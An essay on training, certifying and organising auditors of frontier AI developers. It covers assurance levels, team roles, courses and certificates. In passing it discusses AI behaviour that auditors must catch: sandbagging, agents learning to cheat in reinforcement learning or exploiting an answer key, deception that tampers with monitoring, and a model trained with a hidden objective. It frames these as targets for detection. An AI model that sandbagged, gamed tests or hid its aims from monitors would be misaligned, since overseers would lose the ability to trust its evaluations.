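An auditor must be able to write a clear report without revealing secrets. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to follow a standard structure and state the assumptions behind its conclusions, so that readers can tell when a change at the company has made those conclusions out of date. The company should be able to correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions, so the auditor needs tact and some stubbornness. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. METR paraphrased some of the others and stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

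METR also admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions, and it deserves credit for disclosing this. The pressure is close to what Bauer-Kahan described, though not every evaluator is under it. In a discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood says that his organisation could manage without official relationships with developers. Auditors who need to see inside a company can't manage without them.

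Even a good audit report may not change what a company does. According to Broadband Breakfast, Bogen said in September that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour "without a complementary suite of tools". Auditors can at least make their recommendations specific enough for a board or regulator to check later whether the company followed them.

### How the skills change with the level of assurance

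Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit supports. Access, independence and cost increase with the level, though the researchers describe their cost figures as very uncertain.

| Level | Time | Access | Independence | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a system; a few internal documents | Disclosure of conflicts of interest | Any intentional concealment; undisclosed systems | $300,000–$600,000 |
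| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals; samples of training logs; safety documents; staff interviews | Accredited auditors, cooling-off periods, varied sources of income, published terms | Sophisticated fraud; problems outside the samples | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models; any process or decision; continuous monitoring | Payment from someone other than the developer; an oversight body that sees full reports | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
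| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; hardware; unannounced inspections | Several independently chosen teams, probably with government involvement | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, a small group of evaluators can do most of the work. They test one system and largely accept what the company tells them about the rest. After three weeks, they might report that they found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Even an audit this limited may cost more than estimated. METR's team used about $400,000 worth of credits in six days, which is within the range given for an entire AAL-1 audit.

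AAL-2 auditors repeat some of the company's own tests, check that the model they examined is the one customers use, and look for sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately performs below its ability. This requires a more varied team, with security assessors, good interviewers, specialists in model internals, and a lead auditor who takes responsibility for the whole audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. METR's investigation doesn't fit neatly on the scale. Its access to raw transcripts went beyond AAL-1, but six days on one incident is far less than AAL-2 requires.

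Auditors at the first two levels assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. At AAL-3 they must be able to catch most concealment, so the work is partly forensic and the team needs engineers who can monitor systems continuously and track the developer's computing power closely enough to notice a large undisclosed training run. At AAL-4 the audit must withstand cheating by a company or state with plenty of money and a strong motive. This requires cryptographers, hardware specialists who can test chips for tampering, and inspectors with security clearances. Brundage and colleagues envision AAL-4 for uses such as verifying an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

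They think neither of the top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, is feasible yet. Accounting for computing power is technically difficult, and AAL-3 also depends on detailed logs that prove cryptographically how a company trained its models. The organisational requirements are demanding too, since someone other than the developer must pay for years of work and an oversight body must inspect the audit. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if large investments began soon. That now looks optimistic for AAL-3, because in August METR's team still had to request each set of data from OpenAI and rely mainly on the company's word that nobody had redacted the transcripts.

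### Generalists or specialists

The people Groves and colleagues interviewed agreed that the work takes technical, legal and risk-management knowledge, but they didn't agree on how to apply it or how much of each a practitioner needs. The amount matters because a lawyer who knows enough to follow a discussion of test results may still be unable to tell whether the test was any good. Some interviewees hoped that technical standards would make the scope of the work clearer and more consistent, while others had found that standards limit both the process and its results. Fifteen interviews are too few to settle this, and Groves and colleagues published their findings in July 2025, a year before the Hugging Face attack.

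They recommend separating the skills that every practitioner needs from those that depend on the context. Assessing AI in finance, for example, requires different knowledge from assessing it in social media. They would divide certification the same way, with separate tracks for different specialisms. The skills framework that the UK government has asked for will have to address the same question.

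METR's investigation offers some support for generalists. Three people negotiated for data, designed the analysis, interviewed researchers and wrote the report, which they published within a month of their first visit. A larger team would have spent more of the six days explaining things to each other. But this worked because the three had only seven questions about one incident and didn't have to assess OpenAI's security or governance. The case for specialists is much stronger when the audit covers a whole company. A mistake in containing a test can do real damage, as it did to Hugging Face, and even a good accountant is unlikely to spot such a mistake in advance.

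Specialists can miss abstraction errors, which tend to occur in the gaps between their subjects. For example, the security assessor may assume that the evaluators tested the internal models, while the evaluators assume that only the public ones matter. To catch such errors, the lead auditor must know enough about each specialist's work to question it and see where two findings conflict, but doesn't need to be able to design a biology test. People who can do this will be hard to find, though the field doesn't need many. If 51 auditors worked in teams of six, they would need eight or nine leads.

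The table divides an AAL-2 audit among six people, with outside specialists for particular subjects. The evaluation scientist and the evaluation engineer need deep experience of frontier AI, and the other four need enough to work with them. A project that is mostly dangerous-capability tests would need more evaluators and fewer examiners of records. Most of the suggested recruits already do similar work. For example, Schellman, the cybersecurity assessment firm that Desai runs, sells accredited AI assurance.

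| Role | Skills | Likely source of recruits |
|---|---|---|
| Lead auditor | Setting the scope, questioning specialists' findings, weighing evidence, signing the report | Audit and assurance firms, safety regulators, experienced evaluators |
| Evaluation scientist | Designing experiments, getting full performance from models, statistics, detecting sandbagging | Evaluation non-profits, universities, former developer staff after a cooling-off period |
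| Evaluation engineer | Running tests at scale, containing agents, checking analysis done by AI | AI and software companies, government AI institutes |
| Security assessor | Protection of model weights, access controls, logs, insider threats | Cybersecurity assessment firms, penetration testers |
| Governance examiner | Tracing decisions through records, interviewing staff, comparing practice with policy | Internal audit, bank supervision, accident investigation |
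| Legal and rights specialist | Access terms, legal standards, confidentiality, redactions, harms to civil rights | Law firms, regulators, digital rights groups |
| Subject specialists, as needed | Biology, chemistry, mental health, and at higher levels hardware and cryptography | Universities, national laboratories, hospitals, chip companies |

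## Training auditors: courses, degrees and supervised work

An accountant, a penetration tester and a machine-learning researcher each know part of an AI auditor's job and have to learn the rest. Several courses teach some of what they lack, and a good school could probably cover the classroom part in four or five months. Trainees then need to work on real audits alongside experienced auditors, which is harder to arrange because both are scarce.

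### University programmes and law courses

The closest thing to a degree in the field is the International Programme on AI Evaluation, which first ran from February to May 2026. ValgrAI, a graduate school and research network in Valencia, sponsored it, and the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving funded it. *Exploring the Science of AI Evaluation* (Mason-Williams, 2026) gives a participant's account. More than 600 people applied for 40 places, so many people seem to want this training.

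*The world's first academic programme dedicated to AI Evaluation* describes a course with 90 hours of online work, 20 hours of hands-on classes and a 40-hour week in Valencia. The course led to a diploma worth 15 European credits, a quarter of a typical one-year master's degree. In the announcement, *International Programme on AI Evaluations*, applicants were told to expect about 20 hours of work a week, so participants probably spent about as long studying alone as in class. The organisers wanted graduate students and people who might later make decisions about AI, including technical researchers on safety teams.

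Participants studied statistics, human-computer interaction and psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities. They heard from staff at the UK AI Security Institute, the EU AI Office, Apollo Research and Google DeepMind, among others, and finished with a research project. Mason-Williams presented work with Microsoft Research on how large models' behavioural tendencies affect their performance on reasoning tasks. He came away convinced that an evaluation makes sense only in relation to the question someone is asking, which is a good lesson for an auditor. But the published descriptions cover measuring models in much more detail than examining companies. A graduate would still have to learn how to trace a decision through company records or question a reluctant manager.

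It is too early to tell where the 40 will work. Mason-Williams was still working on his doctorate in September. He says the organisers wanted to relieve a shortage of evaluation experts in research labs as well as government institutes, so some graduates may work for the companies that auditors examine. The organisers hope to expand the programme into a full master's degree. A large intake would help, but one that relied on the same funder would do little to answer critics of evaluators' ties to effective altruism, the movement Coefficient Giving came from.

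Shorter courses cover parts of the subject. IRDTA's *AIces 2026* lists a course on measurement for safer AI by Savannah Thais of the City University of New York. It covers benchmarks, fairness analysis, robustness testing and common mistakes. One mistake is contamination, when a model has already seen the test questions in training. Another is a failure of construct validity, when a test doesn't measure what its designers claim. For instance, a biology quiz may show that a model remembers textbooks, but not whether it could help someone in a laboratory. An auditor needs to spot both mistakes in a developer's own results.

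Law schools have begun to teach some of the other skills auditors need. Irwin writes that Kevin Frazier's courses at the University of Texas cover some of the skills that independent verification organizations need. Frazier directs a programme on AI and law that puts students in touch with start-ups in Austin, according to Texas Law's *Kevin Frazier*. In a Texas Law interview, *Building the AI Future* (2025), he described a spring course that would pair students with AI labs, venture capital firms and non-profits to work on unsettled legal questions. Students would learn a good deal about how people at the companies think, though a participating lab may also be looking for people to hire.

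Law professor Tom Nachbar and computer scientist David Evans teach an AI course together at the University of Virginia. Nachbar says that students build their own chatbots, which makes the class much more technical than most law courses (Evans, 2025, *New Classes Explore Promise and Predicaments of Artificial Intelligence*). Neither the Texas nor the Virginia course would turn a lawyer into an evaluator, but they might be enough for the legal specialist on a mixed team, who has to follow technical arguments but not produce them.

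### Bootcamps, auditor courses and learning on the job

People who want to do technical work on AI safety often start with a bootcamp or a research fellowship. ARENA is a full-time bootcamp of about a month for people who can already program. Its materials include a section on evaluations, in which students write test questions, run them on a model and build simple agents. MATS pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors for about three months. Graduates of either should make good candidates for the two frontier AI posts on a six-person audit team. MATS also provides the supervision that most courses lack, but its mentors supervise research, where people can change the question if their data turn out to be poor. An auditor usually has to report on the question in the contract even when the data are poor.

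Other courses are specifically for auditors. BABL AI, an audit firm, sells online training in auditing algorithms, and the non-profit ForHumanity teaches people to audit against its own criteria. Both developed around ordinary commercial software and laws such as New York City's, so their students learn about bias testing, documentation and conflicts of interest. This is useful groundwork for a governance examiner, but it doesn't prepare anyone to judge whether a frontier model is hiding its capabilities.

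In December 2023, Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* reported the launch of the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors. Its founders, who included BABL AI's chief executive, Shea Brown, planned a training curriculum and eventually a certificate. Nearly three years later the field still has no shared curriculum, so founding an association probably isn't enough to create one.

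Most practitioners have had to learn at work. Cari Miller, who runs the US-based Center for Inclusive Change, described her own training as "all self-driven, self-paced learning" in *Where will AI assurance skills come from?* (2025), from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW). Miller said in May 2025 that no university taught the subject, nine months before the Valencia programme opened.

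Large firms can organise this learning better than individuals can. EY, one of the big accounting firms, tries out AI tools on its own internal systems before it offers them to clients. Gareth James, a partner there, told ICAEW that this gives people who don't develop AI for a living some experience of building a system. But EY presumably has no wish to deceive its own staff, so trainees get little practice with an uncooperative client. EY also awards staff internal badges, from bronze to platinum, for self-paced courses.

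Small evaluation groups have less room for beginners. METR's high salaries suggest that it wants people who can contribute almost immediately. This makes sense for METR, whose staff are already working inside two developers. But if every evaluator hires this way, nobody trains beginners, and competition for experienced people mostly pushes up pay.

### Teaching AI to auditors, or auditing to researchers

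Two obvious groups could retrain as AI auditors. Experienced auditors from finance, security or product safety would need to learn about AI, and machine-learning researchers would need to learn how to audit.

In City AM's *AI will not replace auditors' judgment, says regulator chief*, Richard Moriarty, who heads the UK's audit regulator, describes professional scepticism, challenging management and making fine judgements as central to an auditor's work. He was defending accountants against automation, so he had reason to stress what machines can't do. But an AI auditor needs the same habits when a developer says that missing records don't matter. Experienced financial auditors also know how to keep working papers that a colleague can check, and they are used to clients who dislike the findings.

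They usually can't design an experiment on a model or tell when someone else's is bad. Dan Howl of BCS told ICAEW that AI assurance requires a basic grasp of statistics and Bayesian probability, a way of revising an estimate as evidence arrives. Suppose one model in ten sandbags, and a test catches 80% of those models but also flags 10% of honest ones. Among 100 models, the test would correctly flag eight and wrongly flag nine, so a flagged model is slightly more likely to be honest than not. An auditor who knew only that the test "catches 80%" would probably get this wrong.

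James would go further than Howl and have auditors help build an AI system before they assess one. This needn't take long, since the Virginia law students do it on a small scale. But building a chatbot takes much less knowledge than understanding how an agent might learn to cheat through reinforcement learning, and a financial auditor might need years of study to investigate that alone.

Machine-learning researchers start with most of this technical knowledge, but they may never have had to keep evidence that would hold up in a dispute, or interview someone whose lawyer has told them what to say. Their incentives have also been different, since a surprising result in one experiment can make a good paper even if the researcher says nothing about the rest of the company. An auditor who finds nothing surprising still has to explain what the team examined and how confident readers should be in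 the findings.

There is little evidence on how long either conversion takes. Irwin warns that training may take longer than many people realise, but gives no figure. The Valencia programme and the nuclear inspectors' six months of initial training show how long organisers were willing to teach, not how long students needed. The inspectors' training time also probably understates what AI auditors need, because inspectors are already experienced when recruited and their task is much better defined.

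My guess would be that either group can learn enough in six months to do a limited job well — but the limits differ. — 

By then, an experienced auditor could plausibly be examining governance records but would be far from designing tests for sandbagging. A researcher could be running tests under an auditor's rules but would need to work on several complete audits before leading one. Miller made a similar division when she told ICAEW that someone who assesses performance needs to be a data scientist, while someone who looks at governance might be an industrial psychologist. Teaching auditors and researchers to work together is more realistic than training each to do the other's job.

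An audit school could measure this fairly cheaply by giving auditors and researchers the same closed case before the course, at three months and at the end, and recording which faults each group found. The exercise would also measure whether auditors who see the same evidence reach similar conclusions, which Brundage and colleagues want the field to track.

### Recruiting from universities

Brundage and colleagues propose giving graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and professors extra training and paid audit work. Many of them already have the technical skills. The students would earn some money and gain relevant experience during their studies, and the field would get a large pool of recruits who don't work for a developer.

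Under this plan, people without accreditation could still take limited roles, such as technical analysis. A doctoral student might check whether a developer's test results can be reproduced, while the lead auditor would remain responsible for the conclusions. Technical analysis suits part-time work much better than interviews or a long stay at a company's office.

A hundred students who each worked one day a week for 40 weeks would supply 800 person-weeks a year, about half of the 1,536 estimated earlier for eight developers with one model each. The usable amount would be much smaller, because students need supervision and a team can't divide every task into one-day pieces.

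Many of these students will want jobs at the companies they audit. Nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, according to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026). A student who tests a developer's model in the spring and applies for a job there in the autumn has a reason to be lenient. Outsiders may suspect bias even if the student tests the model fairly.

In an opinion piece favouring stronger oversight, Hatheway adds that academics who stay in universities rely on corporate partnerships for computing power, which affects the questions they ask. This dependence is understandable, since companies own most of the computers. Pay matters too. Hashim (2026), in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, reports that median salaries for US professors of philosophy, political science and economics range from $80,000 to $124,000, and that an entry-level research economist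 at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. Several well-known academics in these subjects have recently joined Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the revolving door between auditors and developers and propose a cooling-off period for people who move in either direction, but they leave the details open. If the auditor is a student, the public would want to bar them from joining the company they audited. That company would probably want to bar them from joining its rivals, since the student has seen its secrets. With both rules in force, one term of audit work could shut a new graduate out of most of the frontier industry.

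A more workable rule might bar students from working for the audited company for a year and rely on confidentiality agreements to protect the company from rivals. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees of developers could do narrow technical work as subcontractors when a long cooling-off period would be too restrictive. The same limit would suit students, as long as they disclose job applications and the lead auditor can remove them from a project. Professors would have to disclose research funding and donated computing time. These rules would keep people with conflicts of interest away from the final judgement, though they wouldn't remove the conflicts.

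### A six-month course

The course below is based on the skills and training described so far, but no school teaches it in this form. Assuming 35 hours a week, it would take about 900 hours, roughly twice the normal workload for a 15-credit diploma. It is for recruits who already have a relevant profession or a technical degree.

| Weeks | Subject | Main exercise |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Foundations: how developers build and use models, types of harm, audit principles, law | Set the scope of an audit and find out what it would miss |
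| 4–7 | Experimental design and statistics | Work out how much of an agent's activity a set of records covers |
| 8–12 | Hands-on evaluation | Build a test, run it on an open model and repeat another team's test |
| 13–15 | Security and evidence handling | Contain an agent and document every change to the evidence |
| 16–18 | Governance audit | Compare a company's policy with its records and interview its staff |
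| 19–26 | Supervised audits | Take part in one audit and one evaluation |

Auditors and researchers should spend some of the foundations period apart. The auditors could build a chatbot, as the Virginia students do, while the researchers learn about working papers, independence and the legal meaning of a signed opinion. The two groups would then plan an audit together. The instructors could give them a case in which a company guards its public model well and its internal one poorly, and see whether anyone asks about the internal one.

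Statistics classes can use problems from real investigations. In its first check of OpenAI's transcripts, METR's team traced three of 15 attack messages. This is 20%, but with so few messages the true share could plausibly have been from about 7% to 45%. A trainee should be able to calculate that range and explain why the sample was still enough to show that a lot was missing. Trainees can also practice interpreting clean results. If a model behaves well in 100 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, which is a lot for an agent that customers use millions of times.

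Trainees could practice with Inspect, a free tool from the UK AI Security Institute. A test in Inspect has a dataset of tasks, a solver that controls how the model attempts them, and a scorer that marks the results. Each part can go wrong separately. A weak solver may make a capable model look harmless, and a badly written scorer may reward a model that found the answer key. Trainees could run the same tasks with and without software tools to see how much the score changes. Instructors might also include some impossible tasks, since ExploitGym showed how badly agents can behave when given them.

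The security classes would cover containment and protecting confidential material. Trainees would also learn to calculate a file's hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. An auditor who records the hash when a file arrives can later show that nobody on the team has changed it. The hash doesn't show that the file was genuine when the company handed it over, so trainees need to learn other checks for that.

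In the governance classes, trainees would follow one release decision through emails, test results and meeting minutes, then question instructors who play the people involved. One instructor should politely evade questions, because real managers often will. Under the Center for Democracy and Technology's guidelines, as Jefferson Public Radio describes them, audits should examine a company's incentives as well as its technology. Trainees might discover, for example, that a manager's bonus depended on the release date. They would finish by writing a report, then a public version that protects secrets without changing the conclusions.

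Eight weeks of supervised work is probably too short, because one audit in the earlier estimate takes 12 weeks and an evaluation takes another five. Letting trainees finish both would lengthen the course to about eight months. Alternatively, a school could keep the six-month course and require graduates to complete the rest of the supervised work before they sign findings alone, though whoever certifies them would have to decide that.

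### The shortage of supervised work

In November 2026 there were only five prominent placements of independent evaluators inside developers, one at Anthropic and four at OpenAI. If each took two trainees, ten people could train this way. In many cases OpenAI would have to approve the trainees first, and a company worried about leaks has little reason to admit beginners. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI gives its assessors very different amounts of time and access, so two trainees might spend the same number of weeks there but gain quite different experience.

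The laws will create more training places, but slowly. Under the middle estimate for eight developers, there would be eight audits and 24 evaluations a year. With two trainees on each, that makes 16 places on audits and 48 on evaluations. If every trainee must complete one of each, the field could train 16 people a year. Training 51 would take over three years, even if nobody left and there were already enough auditors to do the work the trainees learn on.

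Finding supervisors who know what good work looks like is harder than finding time for supervision. If a supervisor gives each trainee a day a week, two trainees take up about 7% of the working time of a team of six, and they should do some useful work in return. But even experienced people can lack the methods they would need to teach. After the Hugging Face inquiry, Ryan Greenblatt, who has more experience of this work than almost anyone, admitted that he lacked good approaches for understanding what AI agents are doing and aiming at when many of them work together. Trainees in this part of the field would be learning alongside their supervisors, who couldn't always tell them whether they were right.

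Schools can train auditors with practice cases. They could take an open model, train it to hide a particular ability and ask trainees to find it. They could also build a fictional company with thousands of documents and a few planted faults. Instructors know the answers in these cases, unlike in a real audit, so they can tell whether a trainee who found nothing did a careful audit or missed a fault. But instructors can only plant faults they think of, and a fictional company gives trainees no practice with employees who fear losing their jobs.

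Published investigations are another source of cases. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators should share their results so that others can judge the quality of the work. Sharing results would also help teachers. METR's account of the Hugging Face attack is detailed enough for several exercises and includes the mistakes its AI agents made. METR's later assessment of Anthropic would be harder to teach from because the company redacted parts of it.

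The remaining option is to make training part of the access agreement. A law or a developer's pledge could reserve two places on each audit team for trainees, who would be bound by the same confidentiality rules as the rest of the team. The audit organisation would choose the trainees, and the developer could object only for stated security reasons. Adding two people to a team of six would modestly increase the risk of a leak, and developers may reasonably raise this concern. Without such places, however, developers will keep depending on the few evaluators they already know.

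## Examining and certifying individual auditors

After a trainee has taken a course and done some supervised work, somebody has to decide whether they are ready to sign an audit finding. Several organisations already sell certificates in AI auditing or governance. The better certificates show that a person understands audit procedure or AI law, but their examinations are multiple-choice, and a candidate could pass any of them without ever having tested a model.

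### The certificates on sale

ISACA, an international association of IT auditors and security professionals, launched the Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) credential in 2025 for people who already have an audit qualification. At first it admitted only certified internal auditors, American CPAs and its own Certified Information Systems Auditors. It began to accept accountants from other bodies that July, according to its *Six additional global credentials now included among prerequisites*, and now lists 16 eligible designations, most of them in accountancy. Auditing tools and techniques make up 21% of the exam, or about 19 of the 90 questions, according to the *Advanced in AI Audit Exam Candidate Guide*. The rest cover AI operations, governance and risk.

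IAPP, which began as an association for privacy professionals, offers a certificate called Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP). Anyone can take the examination, and IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) recommends at least 30 hours of preparation. Candidates learn about AI laws, common frameworks and how to manage a system from design to use. One sample question tests whether they know that an AI system is explainable when people can understand its input, output and functioning. *What is AIGP*, by Training Camp, which sells preparation courses, says about 30% of the questions are based on scenarios.

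PECB, a certification company, examines people who want to audit organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. Its course takes four days, with the examination on the fifth. Candidates can skip the course, according to PECB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor Candidate Handbook*. The training provider Digicomp describes the examination as open-book in *PECB Certified ISO/IEC 42001 Auditor*. All candidates take the same examination, and their experience determines which title they receive. PECB calls newcomers provisional auditors, while a senior lead auditor needs ten years of work experience, including seven in AI, and 1,000 hours of audits.

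Tonex runs one of the shorter courses, a two-day program called Certified AI Auditor. It covers bias, transparency and regulation, for an audience that ranges from data scientists to business leaders.

| Certificate | Who can get it | Examination | Price | Renewal | What a holder has shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISACA, Advanced in AI Audit | Holders of a listed audit or accounting qualification | 90 multiple-choice questions in 2.5 hours | $459 for members, $599 for others, plus $50 to apply | 10 hours of AI training a year and 30 over three years | Knowledge of AI risks and controls, on top of an audit qualification |
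| IAPP, AI Governance Professional | Anyone | 100 multiple-choice questions in 2.75 hours | $649 for members, $799 for others | 20 credits over two years, plus a fee or membership | Knowledge of AI law and good management practice |
| PECB, ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor | People with five years' work, two of them in AI, and 300 hours of audits | 80 multiple-choice questions in 3 hours; 70% to pass | $1,000 for the examination and $500 to apply, without the course | Periodic, with an annual fee | Knowledge of how to audit a company's AI management, and some experience of auditing |
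| Tonex, Certified AI Auditor | No stated prerequisites | None mentioned | No listed price | None mentioned | Attendance at a short introduction |

The non-profit ForHumanity certifies auditors separately for each set of its criteria, such as those for New York City's law on hiring software. This sensibly limits what a certificate covers. But someone who knows the criteria for a hiring tool hasn't shown that they could audit a frontier developer.

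It is hard to tell how many people hold these certificates. *Certification FAQs* from the IAPP gives a figure of more than 41,000 certified professionals, but most of the IAPP's programmes are in privacy and AIGP is the newest. A separate count for AI would be more useful for estimating the supply of auditors.

### How well they fit a frontier audit

Judging by METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, a certificate would need to show that an auditor can do work such as proving that a set of transcripts is incomplete and catching an AI agent's mistakes. A multiple-choice examination doesn't require candidates to do this kind of work.

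An experienced IT auditor with ISACA's certificate would probably be good at some of the other work, such as tracing who approved a release and protecting the evidence. Most of this ability would come from the earlier qualification and years of practice. The AI examination adds evidence that the auditor knows what can go wrong with a model, but not that they can find it. AIGP would help a governance examiner or a lawyer understand a developer's policies, but it is aimed at people who manage AI inside a company, whose habits differ from those of auditors.

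The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is the closest match for the lighter audits that Illinois will require, because its holders learn to plan an audit, examine records, interview staff and report where a company has departed from its own system. But 300 hours is less than nine weeks of full-time work, and a single frontier audit would take each team member 12 weeks by the earlier estimate. PECB also doesn't test whether the auditor spent those hours well. And a company could manage its AI exactly as the standard recommends and still fail to notice that a model was sandbagging.

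On the six-person team described earlier, these certificates would be most useful to the governance examiner and of some use to the lead auditor and the legal specialist. They would do little for the evaluation scientist or the evaluation engineer, the two hardest posts to fill.

Examination conditions also differ from the job. ISACA forbids notes, calculators and phones, which is a reasonable defence against cheating. But auditors who rely on AI agents, as METR's team did, need to show that they know when not to believe the agents.

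### What accreditation adds

ISO/IEC 17024 is the international standard for organisations that certify people. It requires a certifier to analyse the job, decide what competence it needs and write an examination to measure it, but doesn't prescribe a syllabus or a level of difficulty. The examination should be valid, meaning it tests what it claims to test, and reliable, meaning a candidate would get about the same result with different questions or another examiner. TRECCERT, which sells a competing ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for €699, also lists secure examinations, impartial decisions and continued checks on certificate holders among the requirements. A scheme also needs rules for taking certificates away, and PECB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification Scheme* has separate rules for suspension and revocation.

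The standard also deals with a conflict of interest. Organisations that certify people often sell them training, and would like their customers to pass. IAPP says it has to keep its training and certification departments separate, so its instructors know which topics an examination will cover but can't see the questions.

IAPP does a lot of work to set a reliable pass mark. It tries out the questions, analyses the results statistically and has a board of experts decide how many correct answers a competent person should get. It then converts scores to a common scale, so that nobody gains from an easier version of the exam. This is practical with thousands of candidates. If the field trains only 16 frontier auditors a year, as estimated earlier, a certifier will have too few results for such statistics and will have to rely more on having two examiners mark the same work independently.

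The UK government found in September 2025 that no certificate in AI assurance came from a UKAS-accredited organisation, but that finding is out of date. PECB has announced that UKAS has extended PECB's accreditation to its ISO/IEC 42001 lead auditor certificate. For the exact scope, PECB refers readers to its UKAS *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026), issued on November 3. ANAB, the main American accreditation body, has accredited TRECCERT for its own version of the certificate, and TRECCERT claims to be the first in the world to receive such accreditation.

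Accreditation is less clear for the other certificates. IAPP says on its general page that ANAB recognises its certifications, but IAPP's *ANAB Accreditation* names only four privacy certificates, not AIGP. O*NET OnLine's *Certification*, an entry in an American careers database, lists ISACA's AI certificate as accredited by ANAB's parent, the American National Standards Institute, but ISACA didn't mention this in its launch announcement. An employer who cares about accreditation should ask for the current schedule and check that it names the certificate.

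Accreditation is worth having, but it only shows that a certifier tests people properly for the job it has defined. For PECB and TRECCERT, that job is auditing a management system. Nobody has done a proper job analysis for frontier auditing. The teams now inside Anthropic and OpenAI could supply one with fairly little effort if each kept a log of its tasks, the decisions it found difficult and the mistakes it caught. *ISO/IEC 17024:2026*, a blog post by the company CertBetter, describes a revised standard for certifiers, with new requirements for technologies that barely existed when the previous version came out in 2012. A new certification scheme should use the revised version from the start.

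### Why Britain is starting with people

The UK government considered certifying the people who do AI assurance, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting the firms that employ them. It chose to certify people first, mainly because it thought the market wasn't mature enough for the other two.

Under process certification, a firm could get a quality mark for, say, its method of testing for bias. Customers would know better what they were buying, and the mark might help British firms sell abroad. But assurance firms adapt and combine their methods for each client, so it would be hard to say what the mark covered. Approval can also be slow and expensive. The UK government points to the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, where the cost deterred many companies and the process took six months to a year on average. A frontier developer may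 release several models in that time.

Approving the wrong methods was also a risk. The roadmap cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. A quality mark could make such a metric look like established practice and discourage firms from replacing it.

Accrediting firms has the advantage that UKAS already exists and other countries recognise its work. But AI assurance firms sell such varied services that the government thought it would be hard to write one general test of their competence. There are also few technical standards to accredit them against.

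Certifying individuals avoids some of these problems, since a competent person can change methods without waiting for approval. The government also expected certification to help firms win customers and to make the work more attractive to recruits. It took as its model the UK Cyber Security Council, which has a common standard of competence and commitment for the whole profession, with specialisms on top. The roadmap suggests auditing as a possible first specialism in AI assurance because it is more mature than the other kinds.

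The plan's weakness is that certificates depend on good training, which is still scarce. The government therefore wants its consortium to do preparatory work before anyone designs an examination. The consortium, chaired by BCS, started work in June 2026. techUK, the trade association that runs its industry advisory group, lists three tasks for the first year: a voluntary code of ethics, a framework of skills for different roles, and a map of the information that assurance providers need from clients. The syllabus would be based on the skills framework, and the map could help examiners decide what a good candidate should ask to see.

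The code will be hard to write. PECB's code requires its professionals to act solely in the best interest of their employer, their clients, the public and the profession, but in a frontier audit these interests may conflict, for example when a client wants to delay publishing a serious finding. A useful code would specify whose interest comes first and what the auditor should do next, in enough detail for a disciplinary panel to apply it.

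Progress so far has been modest. techUK's *One year on*, the programme for a meeting on September 28, describes work in progress on all three tasks but says the field still has no agreed competency framework or professional body. Since certification is to come after the first year's work, a British certificate for AI auditors looks unlikely before the second half of 2027. It would have to serve auditors who mostly assess ordinary AI systems, so an examination for frontier auditors, whom Illinois needs in 2028, could take longer still.

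BCS has a stake in the outcome, because it called for registration of AI assurance professionals before the government chose this route and would be an obvious candidate to run a scheme. This is no reason to exclude it, since few organisations have the experience. But it would be better if a different body checked whether the people BCS certified could do the work.

### A basic certificate with specialisms

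Brundage and colleagues propose a tiered certificate. The first tier would cover how AI systems work, how to conduct an audit, and ethics. Auditors could then add endorsements in particular subjects, and the requirements would rise over time.

The suggested endorsements are capability evaluation, alignment, control, information security, cybersecurity and biosecurity. An auditor endorsed in alignment would know how to investigate whether a model has aims its developer didn't intend. A control specialist would test whether safeguards hold even when a model tries to get around them.

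Clients and regulators would learn much more from this arrangement than from a single title. If a developer's main risk was that its model could help make biological weapons, anyone could check whether the audit team included a person with the right endorsement. An accountant and a machine-learning researcher could also enter the same profession without claiming to be able to do each other's jobs. Research by the Alan Turing Institute for the UK government supports this division. The institute found that governance auditors need more skill in leadership and strategy, while technical assessors need deeper knowledge of complex AI systems.

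The same research found that every auditor must be able to evaluate the wider effects of AI on society. The list of endorsements from Brundage and colleagues includes none for this or for examining governance, but they offered the list only as an illustration, so both would be easy to add. Certifying a lead auditor is harder, since the most important skill in that role is noticing what all the specialists have missed.

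Brundage and colleagues don't say how many tiers there should be or who should examine the candidates. One workable version would have three certificates.

| Certificate | Assessment | What the holder may do |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | Written examination and a short practical case | Work on audits under supervision |
| Specialist endorsement | Practical examination in one subject, and one supervised audit or evaluation | Sign findings in that subject |
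| Lead auditor | Two complete audits, one of them under observation, and an oral examination | Sign the whole report |

If future lead auditors had to take part in two audits each, the 16 audit training places estimated earlier would produce at most eight leads a year, and only if nobody else used those places. A group of 51 auditors would need about eight leads, so the first ones will probably have to qualify partly on work they did before the scheme existed.

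### What a practical examination could look like

A 2025 experiment shows how examiners could test technical auditors. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden aim, then asked four teams of researchers who did not know the aim to investigate the model.

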